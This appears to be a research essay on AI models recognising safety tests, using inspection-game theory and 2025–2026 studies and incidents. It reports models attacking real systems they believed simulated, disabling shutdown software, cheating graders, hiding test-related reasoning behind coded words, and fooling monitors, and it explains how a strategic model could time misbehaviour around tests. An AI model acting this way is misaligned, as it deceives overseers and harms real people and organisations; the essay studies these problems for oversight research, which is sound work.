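More severe consequences deter misbehaviour as long as the model believes in them. If the model loses L by misbehaving in a test and gains G by misbehaving in real use, raising L from 9G to 99G means that a 1% chance of being tested is enough to deter it, rather than 10%. Developers could also raise L by, for instance, making continued honest work worth something to the model.

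Misbehaviour that takes many separate steps is easier to deter, because any step could turn out to be a test. If each of 20 steps independently has a 5% chance of being a test, the model has only a 36% chance of completing them all without encountering one. If the gain from success is 100 times the loss from being caught, deterring a single-step plan requires a chance of a test above 99%, but deterring a 20-step plan requires only about 21% at each step.

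This protection weakens as the plan advances. After 19 successful steps, the model needs only one more to get the whole prize, and the threshold for that step is 99% again. The protection also requires the model to doubt each step separately. If it can establish once that the whole project is real, it knows that none of the remaining steps is a test.

### Lessons from ticket inspectors and arms control

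Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, when they began to analyse how to verify arms-control agreements. In their inspection games, an inspector with limited resources checks on an inspectee who may be tempted to break a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also covers applications in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

The threshold derived above is a standard result in this field. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows that a state will keep to a treaty if the chance of detecting a violation exceeds the state's gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the sanction. He applies similar reasoning to ticket checks on public transport. If a ticket costs €3 and a passenger caught without one pays €60 instead, checking more than 5% of journeys makes buying a ticket cheaper on average.

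In Munich, the frequency of ticket checks was close to what the theory recommends. The theory also predicts that fines will just cover the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests this was because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before a check, and because the inspectors took too little account of differences in when and how often people travel. He adds that in related work on arms control, inspections have to be most frequent where violations are most profitable. By the same logic, an evaluator should test more often for sabotage or escape instead of spreading tests evenly across everything a model does.

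The frequency of inspection determines whether breaking the rules is worthwhile, but in the standard inspection game the inspector's costs and rewards determine how often people break them. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) explain why in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. Inspectors don't inspect if nobody breaks the rules, and people break the rules if nobody inspects, so the two rates settle where neither side gains by changing. If an inspection costs $1,000 and catching a violation is worth $100,000 to the inspector, the violation rate settles at 1%. Doubling the penalty halves the inspections needed but leaves the violation rate at 1%.

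Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that high penalties can reduce crime after all in finite populations where people copy their more successful peers. That effect depends on random fluctuations in a population, so it is weak evidence about a single model that plans ahead. The standard result is a more useful warning for AI developers. If deterrence works, tests stop finding anything and look like a waste of money. A developer who then cuts back on testing removes the model's reason to behave well.

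An inspector can avoid this by committing publicly to a rate of inspection. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the inspector has a limited number of inspections and decides when to carry them out using a randomising device with known odds. The inspectee sees each inspection as it happens and obeys the rules while any inspections remain. Once they run out, he breaks the rules at every profitable opportunity.

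Suppose there is one inspection in ten periods, the inspectee wants to commit one violation, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from succeeding. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in each of the first nine periods with probability 1/11, and in the last with probability 2/11. The inspectee waits for the inspection and then commits the violation, so he succeeds in 9 cases out of 11 and the inspector never catches him.

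Testing only before release has the same weakness if the model can tell when the tests have ended. Developers would have to keep mixing convincing tests into the model's work after release, and the model would have to believe that they do.

### Hiding what a test is for

*A Framework for Eval Awareness* discusses another way to use uncertainty. A model may know that it is being tested without knowing what the test measures. To cheat, it should appear open and helpful in a test for scheming, pretend to lack dangerous skills in a test for them, and show what it can do on an ordinary benchmark. If it can't tell which test it faces, it has no obvious way to cheat and might fall back on its normal behaviour. The essay calls the desired result "uncertainty-robust consistency", meaning that the model behaves the same way when unsure about the test as it does in real use.

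Hiding a test's purpose may be easier than hiding the test itself, but the essay describes this as an early idea and expresses doubt that the model's fallback behaviour would match its behaviour in real use. For example, a model that is unsure of the purpose might be more cautious. Some purposes are also hard to hide, since a long series of questions about dangerous biology reveals what the evaluator wants to know.

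The essay also suggests that a model might guess a test's purpose at random, in proportion to how likely it considers each one. For dangerous skills, evaluators could overcome this by repeating the test. If the model independently decides to hide a skill in 40% of runs, the chance that it hides the skill in all of ten runs is about 1 in 10,000. Repetition is less useful in tests for scheming. A scheming model would act openly and helpfully if it guessed that the test was for scheming, and would display its skill if it guessed that the test was a benchmark. Neither behaviour would reveal the scheming, even if the guess was wrong.

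### A deterred model passes every test

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) describes two effects of a test that the model can't distinguish from real use. One is *screening*, a form of verification that exposes a misaligned model before release. The other is *disciplining*, or deterrence, which makes a misaligned model behave better. A developer may have to choose between them.

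In their main model, a misaligned AI gains R from each bad action in real use and loses 1 from each good one, so it would rather not be released than work honestly all the time. It will behave well at most R/(R + 1) of the time, or 90% if R is 9. A developer who runs many tests and releases only models that pass every one will almost certainly expose it. If the developer instead sets the pass mark slightly below 90%, the AI will almost certainly be released, and it will behave well about 90% of the time in real use too. That may be acceptable for mild failings, but it clearly isn't for sabotage.

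Screening can still work when the AI has some clues about whether a session is real. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will expose this AI, as long as every clue it could see in real use also appears in tests at some minimum rate. However, the number of tests needed can be very large. Suppose the AI misbehaves only after seeing a particular clue, and then only 10% of the time. If the clue appears in 1 test in 10,000, evaluators need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of catching the AI.

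The result changes if the misaligned AI would rather work honestly than not be released. Chen and colleagues show that the developer can then get it to behave well in every test and in real use. An aligned AI would behave the same way, so the AI's record gives the developer no evidence about which kind it is.

That ignorance matters when the model's circumstances change. Suppose a misaligned model would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by getting away with misbehaviour, and it puts the probability of a test at 15%. The threshold for deterrence is 10%, so it behaves well. Encouraged by this record, the developer gives it a job in which misbehaviour would gain it ten times as much, while the loss from being caught stays the same. The threshold rises to 53%, so a 15% probability no longer deters it.

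## How models behave when they think they are being tested

The case for deterrence depends on models behaving better when they suspect a test, as Hobbhahn reported. OpenAI and Apollo Research saw this effect in 2025 when they added or removed remarks about testing in models' reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*.

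The researchers also trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but the training also made the models more explicit about being in a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) therefore warns that models' growing awareness of being tested may be distorting the results.

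Later experiments have been much less consistent. In some of them, models behaved worse when they suspected a test.

### Guessing the wrong purpose

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in real use. In the test, an agent working on a long task comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide what to do. The real sessions came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and involved comparable decisions.

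All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to the Argentine news site Infobae, which reported the study's figures. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions. Even the rate in real sessions is far above the 0.76% that OpenAI found in its internal coding sessions. The monitors may have differed, but a warning that blocks a task can also make a model suspicious, regardless of who put it there.

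Success depended heavily on what the models thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 46.1% of runs overall, but in 61.3% when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings and in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in something the model reads, such as a web page, and a safe model should ignore it. A model that expects one may mistake a genuine warning for an injection and ignore it, believing that this is how to pass.

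These success rates alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour, because a warning that was easy to understand could have made a model more likely both to guess the purpose and to comply. Hsu and Arnesen therefore tried telling models about the test. Telling them only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct purpose and naming a wrong one changed success rates substantially in opposite directions.

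The plain statement may have had little effect because, in most test runs, the models had already worked out that they were being evaluated. Adding the statement to copies of real sessions, where models voice suspicion much less often, would better test whether awareness by itself affects behavior.

Wrong guesses may not explain the whole gap either. If the averages held for every model, a model that always expected a prompt injection would succeed 38.5 points less often than one that always guessed correctly. The largest gap is almost that big, so wrong guesses could fully explain it only if the model guessed wrong almost every time. Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself, since the researchers matched tests with real cases only approximately. If warnings in real work are usually clearer or easier to obey, models would respect more of them even if they were equally suspicious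 in both settings.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published a month later, links the gap to models that metagame heavily. OpenAI has also seen metagaming increase during training. The paper also reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore help a developer choose between models, although six is a small sample. The raw test scores would have made all six models look more careless than they were.

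This result also makes hiding a test's purpose less promising. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* suggested that a model unsure of the purpose might fall back on its normal behaviour, but in many runs of this test, the model guessed a purpose and acted on the guess.

### Better behaviour in more realistic tests

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) also reports that models behaved better when a test looked more like real use. The method uses a linear probe to score how realistic a prompt is, rewrites the prompt to be more realistic without changing the task, and has a judge model compare the answers to both versions. On 371 strategic role-playing prompts, rewriting raised the average probe score by 30%. Deception fell by about 25%, while honesty and refusals each rose by about 13%. Claude Opus 4.1 had the largest fall in deception, at 29%.

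The paper's abstract opens with the claim that benchmarks often overestimate how trustworthy models are, but in its own results the original, more test-like prompts produced more deception. Role-playing may be part of the reason. A model that treats a prompt as a game may consider lying a legitimate move, and realistic wording could make it less likely to see the prompt that way. It also makes sense for a model to refuse a harmful request more often if the harm might be real.

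The probe is a weak point because probes easily respond to wording and layout instead of purpose. The paper reports that behaviour changed more where the probe's score rose more, but other changes in the text could have caused both. More realistic scenes also don't always improve behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with harm more often after Ahlqvist and colleagues made their scenes more realistic, though the revision also made the temptations subtler.

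Training can also teach a model to behave worse when it expects a grade. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. Many such environments contain badly made or impossible tasks, on which a model can score well only by cheating. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated and hacked in graded tasks but was no worse than an ordinary version elsewhere. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

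Hacker Opus is an extreme case that its makers produced on purpose, but it shows that a model can associate grading with permission to break rules instead of with being watched. An obvious test would have shown its worst behavior, which a disguised test might have missed. The disguised test would not necessarily have been the better guide to real use, because programmers routinely ask models to write code that has to pass automatic checks, and these checks can look a lot like a grader.

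### One sentence about a benchmark

Claude Fable 5.2 seems to fit the usual assumption much better. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested it on a honeypot in which models can cheat by taking a shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice began the prompt with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Four days earlier, peralice had written about how often models keep cheating even when it should be obvious that they are in a test.

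The added sentence states both that this is a test and that the test is about behaviour, which comes close to naming its purpose. The result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the purpose matters more than the fact of being tested. One control would be a sentence about a benchmark that measures programming speed. If that made Fable 5.2 cheat more, the purpose would be the better explanation.

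Fable 5.2 also did well on honeypots without the sentence. On a set that peralice's group is developing, it cheated in about 10% of runs on average, and in almost no runs in most environments. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on a programming task whose exploitable flaws were not a deliberate trap. peralice's impression was that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, its low cheating rate on honeypots is weak evidence of honesty elsewhere.

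Some of the cheating was hard to spot. Fable 5.2 described its solutions using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. When peralice skimmed these runs, the grader seemed to have mistaken honest work for cheating. A less careful grader would have given the model an even better score.

peralice called the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days. It was also expensive, so peralice tried only the change to the prompt that had seemed most telling in earlier tests. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid". peralice later changed the title, pointing readers to a comment by Tim Hua, and was no longer so sure that the description was true. The experiment doesn't require it to be true. It shows how the model reacts when someone tells it about a benchmark, which is different from suspecting one everywhere.

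Anthropic's published audits give little or no estimate of whether awareness of being tested makes its newest models behave better or worse, or by how much, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In the audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

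The model's misbehaviour rate without test awareness could therefore be much higher or lower than the measured rate. If awareness prevented all misbehaviour in those 43% of transcripts, and the model would otherwise have misbehaved there as often as in the rest, the rate without awareness would be about 1.75 times the measured rate (1 / 0.57). It could be higher still if the scenes the model recognised as tests were mostly those with the strongest temptations. If awareness instead caused all the misbehaviour, as it might in a model like Hacker Opus, the rate without awareness would be zero.

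### What the models in the 2026 incidents believed

In the 2026 incidents, models in hacking exercises attacked real systems. Anthropic had given its models a fictional scenario and asked them to break into another machine and find a hidden piece of information. In July, it cited the models' stated reasoning and said they appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said.

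To check what had driven the attacks, Anthropic restarted models from points in the original transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence the models saw.

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The target was part of a simulation. | More signs of reality made it more willing to admit possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. |
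| An internal research model | It had reached a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised this was wrong. | It usually went on attacking. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company, but part of the exercise. | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to go ahead. |

Mythos 5's stated belief probably wasn't the main cause of its attack. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when Anthropic showed them individual tool results from the incident without the earlier context. During the incident, Mythos 5 sometimes responded to such signs by writing that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. It was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. These findings fit Anthropic's diagnosis that the model's reasoning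 was biased.

Opus 4.7 raises a different problem. It correctly identified the company as real but wrongly assumed that it had permission, and it hardly ever questioned that assumption. It would have scored well on a test that measured only whether it could recognise reality.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, whereas the access in Anthropic's tests was accidental. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 instances in total, involving Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and says the institute knew of no real-world harm.

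In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attacked. In reruns by Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI, even explicit statements that the target was real didn't stop the model. In its own scenario, Anthropic found that strong enough evidence did stop it. In both investigations, weaker evidence changed what the model said more than what it did.

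The incidents don't isolate the effect of suspicion, because the models were also stuck. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set up its tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, and that the institute believes this pushed the models towards more creative and transgressive attempts. The institute also said it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to manipulate people. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no intended solution within its limits. Either condition could have contributed to the attacks.

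In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. The replication therefore can't show whether they would stop if the same scene were real. Making the simulation more convincing and then counting harmful actions wouldn't answer that either, because a model that takes one might have believed the scene was real or might have recognized that it was simulated.

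### Being watched and being in a simulation

None of the models in these studies clearly behaved like the strategic misaligned model that deterrence is meant to restrain. Most of the misbehaviour came from models misreading a test or trying hard to finish a task. The threshold for deterrence assumes a model that weighs the risk of punishment, so it doesn't fit these models well. Fable 5.2 comes closest, but it may have changed its behaviour because the added sentence revealed what the evaluator wanted, rather than because it weighed that risk.

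A model that suspects a test may have more reason to hold back, because it expects someone to watch and object to misbehaviour, or less reason, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The sentence about a benchmark that measures behaviour suggested to Fable 5.2 that someone was watching, while the hacking exercise suggested to Mythos 5 that it was in a harmless simulation.

Even a strategic model would need to know what the supposed tester wanted to see. If it suspected a prompt injection test while doing real work, it might ignore a genuine warning to look safe. Its suspicion would then cause the kind of accident that Hsu and Arnesen measured, even though the model was trying to behave well for the evaluator.

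This makes it riskier to give real work the look of a test. Let q be the developer's estimate of the probability that its model is strategic and misaligned, D the harm that extra suspicion would prevent in such a model, and C the harm it would add in any other model. Making real use look staged reduces expected harm only if

q × D > (1 − q) × C

If q is 1%, D must be more than 99 times as large as C. That is possible, since a strategic model with a chance to seize power could do far more damage than a careless coding assistant. But nobody has measured D, and results from 2026 suggest that C can be substantial. If the test's staged appearance explains the whole gap in Hsu and Arnesen's study, making Codex's real work look the same way would lead models to respect 10 to 37 fewer of every 100 warnings. In security work, C would also include attacks on real systems.

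Planted signs of a simulation could mislead monitors too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that its surroundings were simulated and no real harm was occurring. A developer that added such signs to real work to deter misbehaviour could therefore become less able to catch it.

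It would be safer to make the model expect oversight without suggesting that its surroundings are fake. A developer could monitor real use more closely and tell the model so. This would give a strategic model a reason to hold back without giving a reckless one a new excuse to misbehave. Under Anthropic's published principles, which cheema quotes, Claude is already supposed to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and to act as if the consequences may be real. Mythos 5's conduct shows that training had not made this behavior reliable, at least in hacking exercises.

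## How growing capability shifts the balance

More capable models are better at finding flaws in a test, but testers can also use them to build tests with fewer flaws. Progress may help testers less than it helps the models they test.

### Does recognition grow with size?

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied linear probes to 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the internal signal separating tests from real use grew with model size along a power law, meaning each doubling in size strengthens it by the same factor. They hoped this would allow forecasts about larger models not yet built.

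The evidence for such a law was weak. The researchers left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, suspecting that these models had been trained on test material. For one OpenAI model, changing the standard text wrapped around each message substantially changed the score. The researchers also scored each model by its best layer, which favours large models because they usually have more layers.

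*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 open models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and found no consistent rise in evaluation awareness with model size. It measured how well a probe of each model's internal activations could distinguish test texts from other texts, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. In Qwen 2.5, the score rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.59 in the largest. The highest score, 0.87, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, yet that model did about as well as guessing when asked directly whether a text came from a test. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the test items.

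Noël showed that rewording a probe can reverse this kind of trend, so neither study provides much evidence about the strongest models. Li and colleagues found better evidence, with scores rising within model families, but newer models differ from older ones in training as well as size.

### What training adds

Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. This stage rewarded the model for succeeding at difficult tasks. On a set of alignment tests, the share of runs in which it wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The model never wrote this in capability tests, but metagaming (reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's story) increased there too, and it began searching its surroundings for a grader it assumed existed.

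In a test that tempts the model to falsify its records, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Incentives seem to matter more. In another test, the model learns that a high score will stop its developer from deploying it, which gives it a reason to underperform. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased during training, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment.

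The rest of o3's training, which included safety training, had uneven effects. In the record-keeping test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. The researchers can't yet tell which, and the better behaviour isn't enough to decide, because a model that silently recognised the test would also behave well.

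Results from other tests are evidence against a general improvement in motives. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

Remarks about being tested also became more common as the open Olmo 3 models were trained. Heidari and colleagues found at least a weak sign of awareness of being tested in 0.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers before its training as an assistant, and in 6.1% after its training to reason at length. The smaller model's rate rose from 0.5% to 3.2%.

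All these figures concern recognising tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the responses they sampled from real ChatGPT use, but none of those cases showed that the model knew it was in real use. A strategic model that waits for a safe opportunity needs to recognise real use, and there is much less evidence that training has increased this ability. A model could have the ability without writing about it.

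### Newer models in 2026

In June 2026 Neo Research, a safety organisation in Singapore, reported that several Chinese models could recognise safety tests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on evaluation awareness, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%, according to *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, AI Safety Speaker events' announcement of a talk by Neo Research's founder. The announcement also says that Chinese models are "rapidly developing" the ability, but one round of tests can't show how quickly it is developing.

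Later reports show that the behaviour persisted. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* examined 2,544 runs of Moonshot's next model. In about 61% of them, Kimi K3 mentioned a grader or a reference solution, or reasoned about how the test was made. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5 was 28%. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the Beijing group Fangcun AI said in October that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often appeared to recognise its tests. The model still disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, though in only 2% when told to allow the shutdown.

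These rates may depend as much on the test as on the model. When Lim and Neo had models continue real coding sessions, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each raised the possibility of a test in only 2 of 300 runs. The studies counted different kinds of remark, but a benchmark task gives a model far more reason to mention graders than a half-finished software project does.

Anthropic's figures come from models' internal activity, so they depend less on what a model writes. According to cheema, awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

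### What testers gain

Stronger models build more convincing tests. Kissane and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 stage three ordinary coding tasks, such as fixing a failing test. Opus's scenes were more realistic throughout, with or without real system prompts and code supplied by the researchers. The real materials improved both models' scenes overall.

Newer auditors may have less need for materials such as real codebases. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors. In eight of ten combinations of auditor, tested model and behaviour, the scenes averaged between 7.4 and 8.7 out of 10 for realism, and adding a real codebase changed the average by at most 0.6. But the judges rated each scene without a real session beside it, so a scene that scored 8 could still be judged less realistic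 than a real session in every direct comparison.

Testers can also improve a simulator by repeatedly trying it on a judge, as OpenAI did before its simulated coding sessions reached a win rate of 49.5%. And as more people use models for work, testers have more real sessions to build on. In Lim and Neo's results, the choice of real session to continue accounted for 92% of the variance in a test's realism win rate, while the choice of tested model and temptation together accounted for less than 1%. Their auditor was a cheap model, so good source sessions can evidently make up for a weaker auditor. The supply of real sessions still lags behind the newest abilities, though.

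Ahlqvist and colleagues compare the two sides' gains most directly. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 staged scenes for three models of increasing capability. A copy of each tested model then judged how real the scenes staged for that model looked. The researchers also tried to improve every step of a scene through 11 rounds of criticism and revision.

| Model tested | Win rate of ordinary scenes | Win rate after 11 rounds of revision |
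|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 11% |

Revision helped against every model, and nearly quadrupled the rate for Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.7's revised scenes only reached about the same level as Sonnet 4.6's unrevised ones. Revision also made the scenes stray from the intended test. In a smaller set of Opus 4.7's scenes, the score for keeping to that test, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

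In *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, OpenAI warns that settings that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. More capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool results, invented data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. OpenAI says this problem also affects its replays of real conversations when another model simulates the tools.

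### Longer tasks

More capable models can work on longer tasks, which give them more to check. Suppose a tester accepts a 5% chance that a task contains at least one flaw. If each checkable step has a chance p of containing a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To stay at 5%, a task with 100 checkable steps can have a flaw rate of about 1 in 1,950 steps, while a task with 1,000 can have only about 1 in 19,500. If the tester kept the old rate for the longer task, the chance of at least one flaw would rise to 40%.

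The requirement is stricter if every step also has to be consistent with every other step. Going from a hundred steps to a thousand raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 499,500, so the chance of a clash in each pair would have to fall about a hundredfold. If the newer model also notices half of all flaws, where the older one noticed a tenth, the flaw rate per step has to fall fivefold on top of the tenfold drop for the longer test, or fiftyfold in total.

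These figures apply to flaws that never occur in real use. The standard is less strict for mistakes that also occur in real use, because the model can only compare how often they happen. Suppose 1% of steps go wrong in tests and 0.5% in real use, and that tests and real sessions are equally common. A model that judges only by the number of mistakes would misclassify about 38% of sessions after 100 steps, but only about 18% after 1,000. To keep the misclassification rate at about 38% after 1,000 steps, the tester would have to lower the rate of mistakes in tests from 1% to about 0.66%. When sessions are ten times as long, the gap between the two rates needs to shrink only about threefold (the square root of ten), because chance variation hides small differences.

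Some misbehaviour appears mainly in long tasks, so testers who keep their tests short may miss it. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their scenes longer and more realistic, Claude Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't performed and more often skipped required approvals. The shorter scenes had given it fewer chances to do either.

Testers can also begin with a long real session and invent only the end. If 990 of 1,000 steps are real, they have to invent only ten, and a flaw rate of about 1 in 195 invented steps keeps the chance of any flaw in the test at 5%. But an older model usually took the earlier steps, so the test can't show whether the new model would have created the same situation.

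### Testing a model with its equal

A developer can have a model build its own tests, so the auditor never has to be weaker than the model being tested. But equal strength doesn't seem to be enough to make the tests realistic. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' main experiment, scenes that Sonnet 4.6 staged for itself had a win rate of 10%, and scenes that Opus 4.7 staged for itself had a win rate of 3%. Opus 4.7's scenes reached 66% only when the model being tested was the much weaker Haiku 4.5.

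This fits the conjecture that catching an inconsistent scene is easier than building a consistent one, although Haiku may just be a poor judge. A stronger auditor made little difference against Sonnet 4.6. The win rate was 10% when Sonnet staged the scenes and 12% when Opus 4.7 did. The experiments were separate and used slightly different scenarios, but they suggest that the strength of the tested model mattered more than the strength of the auditor. If a tester needs an auditor much stronger than the tested model, the developer of the most capable model has no such auditor available.

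Ahlqvist and colleagues use copies of the tested model as critics, which is also risky if the model is misaligned. A misaligned copy could deliberately leave a sign that other copies would recognise, or choose not to report flaws it found. The researchers saw no reasoning of this kind and expect that any collusion in current and near-future models could be detected, but they didn't investigate it.

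A copy of the tested model can also weaken a test unintentionally. Only about 9% of GPT-5.5's criticisms mentioned the test's specific purpose, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's, and GPT-5.5's suggestions often led the auditor away from that purpose. The scenes kept to their purpose better when Opus 4.8 was the critic. This gives testers a practical reason to mix models from different developers, even if they don't suspect collusion.

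Safety restrictions can prevent outsiders from using the strongest models as testers. When Slater and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to stage tests of whether a model would follow harmful instructions, OpenAI's service blocked many of the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to judge so many transcripts that the researchers replaced it with three open models. A developer can relax these restrictions for its own staff, but outsiders need its permission to get the same access or to test a model before release. Fangcun AI, for example, had only the public version of DeepSeek's model.

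### How a tester would notice losing

A realism win rate near zero would be an obvious warning that a test seems unrealistic, and some invented scenes for the strongest models already score that low. A rate near 50% would be less informative, because a misaligned judge could produce it by pretending it had to guess.

Counting a model's remarks about tests can be even more misleading. After 11 rounds of revision, Opus 4.7's average score for voicing awareness of a test fell from 19% of the maximum to less than 1%. A tester who looked only at its remarks would have thought the problem was almost solved. But when a copy of the model compared a staged session with a real one, it picked out the staged one 89% of the time. That is easier than noticing a test while working, so Opus 4.7 may in fact have grown less suspicious.

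A model's remarks about being tested can also become harder to recognise. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be overseeing or grading it. It also used "Redwood", probably from the name of the safety organisation Redwood Research, for various things related to deception, evaluation or alignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only through extensive manual review, and a simple search for words like "test" would have missed them.

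Testers could look for problems by giving successive models the same tests. If a new model is better at classifying transcripts but mentions tests less often, as happened between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, its remarks have probably become a poor measure of what it notices. This wouldn't prove that the model is hiding anything, but testers should no longer take its silence as evidence that it hasn't noticed a test.

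OpenAI recommends continually checking whether test results still predict behaviour in real use. This would show when a test had stopped working for common failings, such as lying about tools, but it would not expose a strategic misaligned model that behaved well in both tests and real use until it found an opportunity to misbehave that it judged to be real. Evaluators might then discover that their tests had failed only after the model caused the harm the tests were meant to prevent.

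Better tools for detecting unspoken awareness of being tested could give an earlier warning, but testers need known cases of awareness to check whether such tools work. Current models provide some cases when they write down their suspicions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are using these remarks to check new detection methods while models still make them.

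## What a recognised test can still show

Testers can still learn something from a test that the model recognises as a test. How much they learn depends on whether the model behaved well or badly, and on what kind of fault they are looking for.

### When the model misbehaves anyway

A model that misbehaves in a test it has recognised has missed an easy chance to look good. It may have failed to realise that anyone would object, cared only about finishing the task, or assumed that the tester wanted the behaviour or that nobody could get hurt. The reason matters because a model that overlooks a harm in a test will probably overlook it in real work too, while one that misbehaves only because it knows the test isn't real might never treat a real user that way.

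On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic says that misbehaviour in a staged audit matters for real use if a similar situation could plausibly arise there and the model would act the same way. Its researchers also try to find out why the model acted as it did, for example whether a model that helped with something harmful missed the harm or saw it and went ahead.

A model's belief that nothing is real doesn't make its misbehaviour irrelevant, because the belief may be wrong. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the UK institute's 43 test runs. The chance that a model does harm in real use because of such a mistake is

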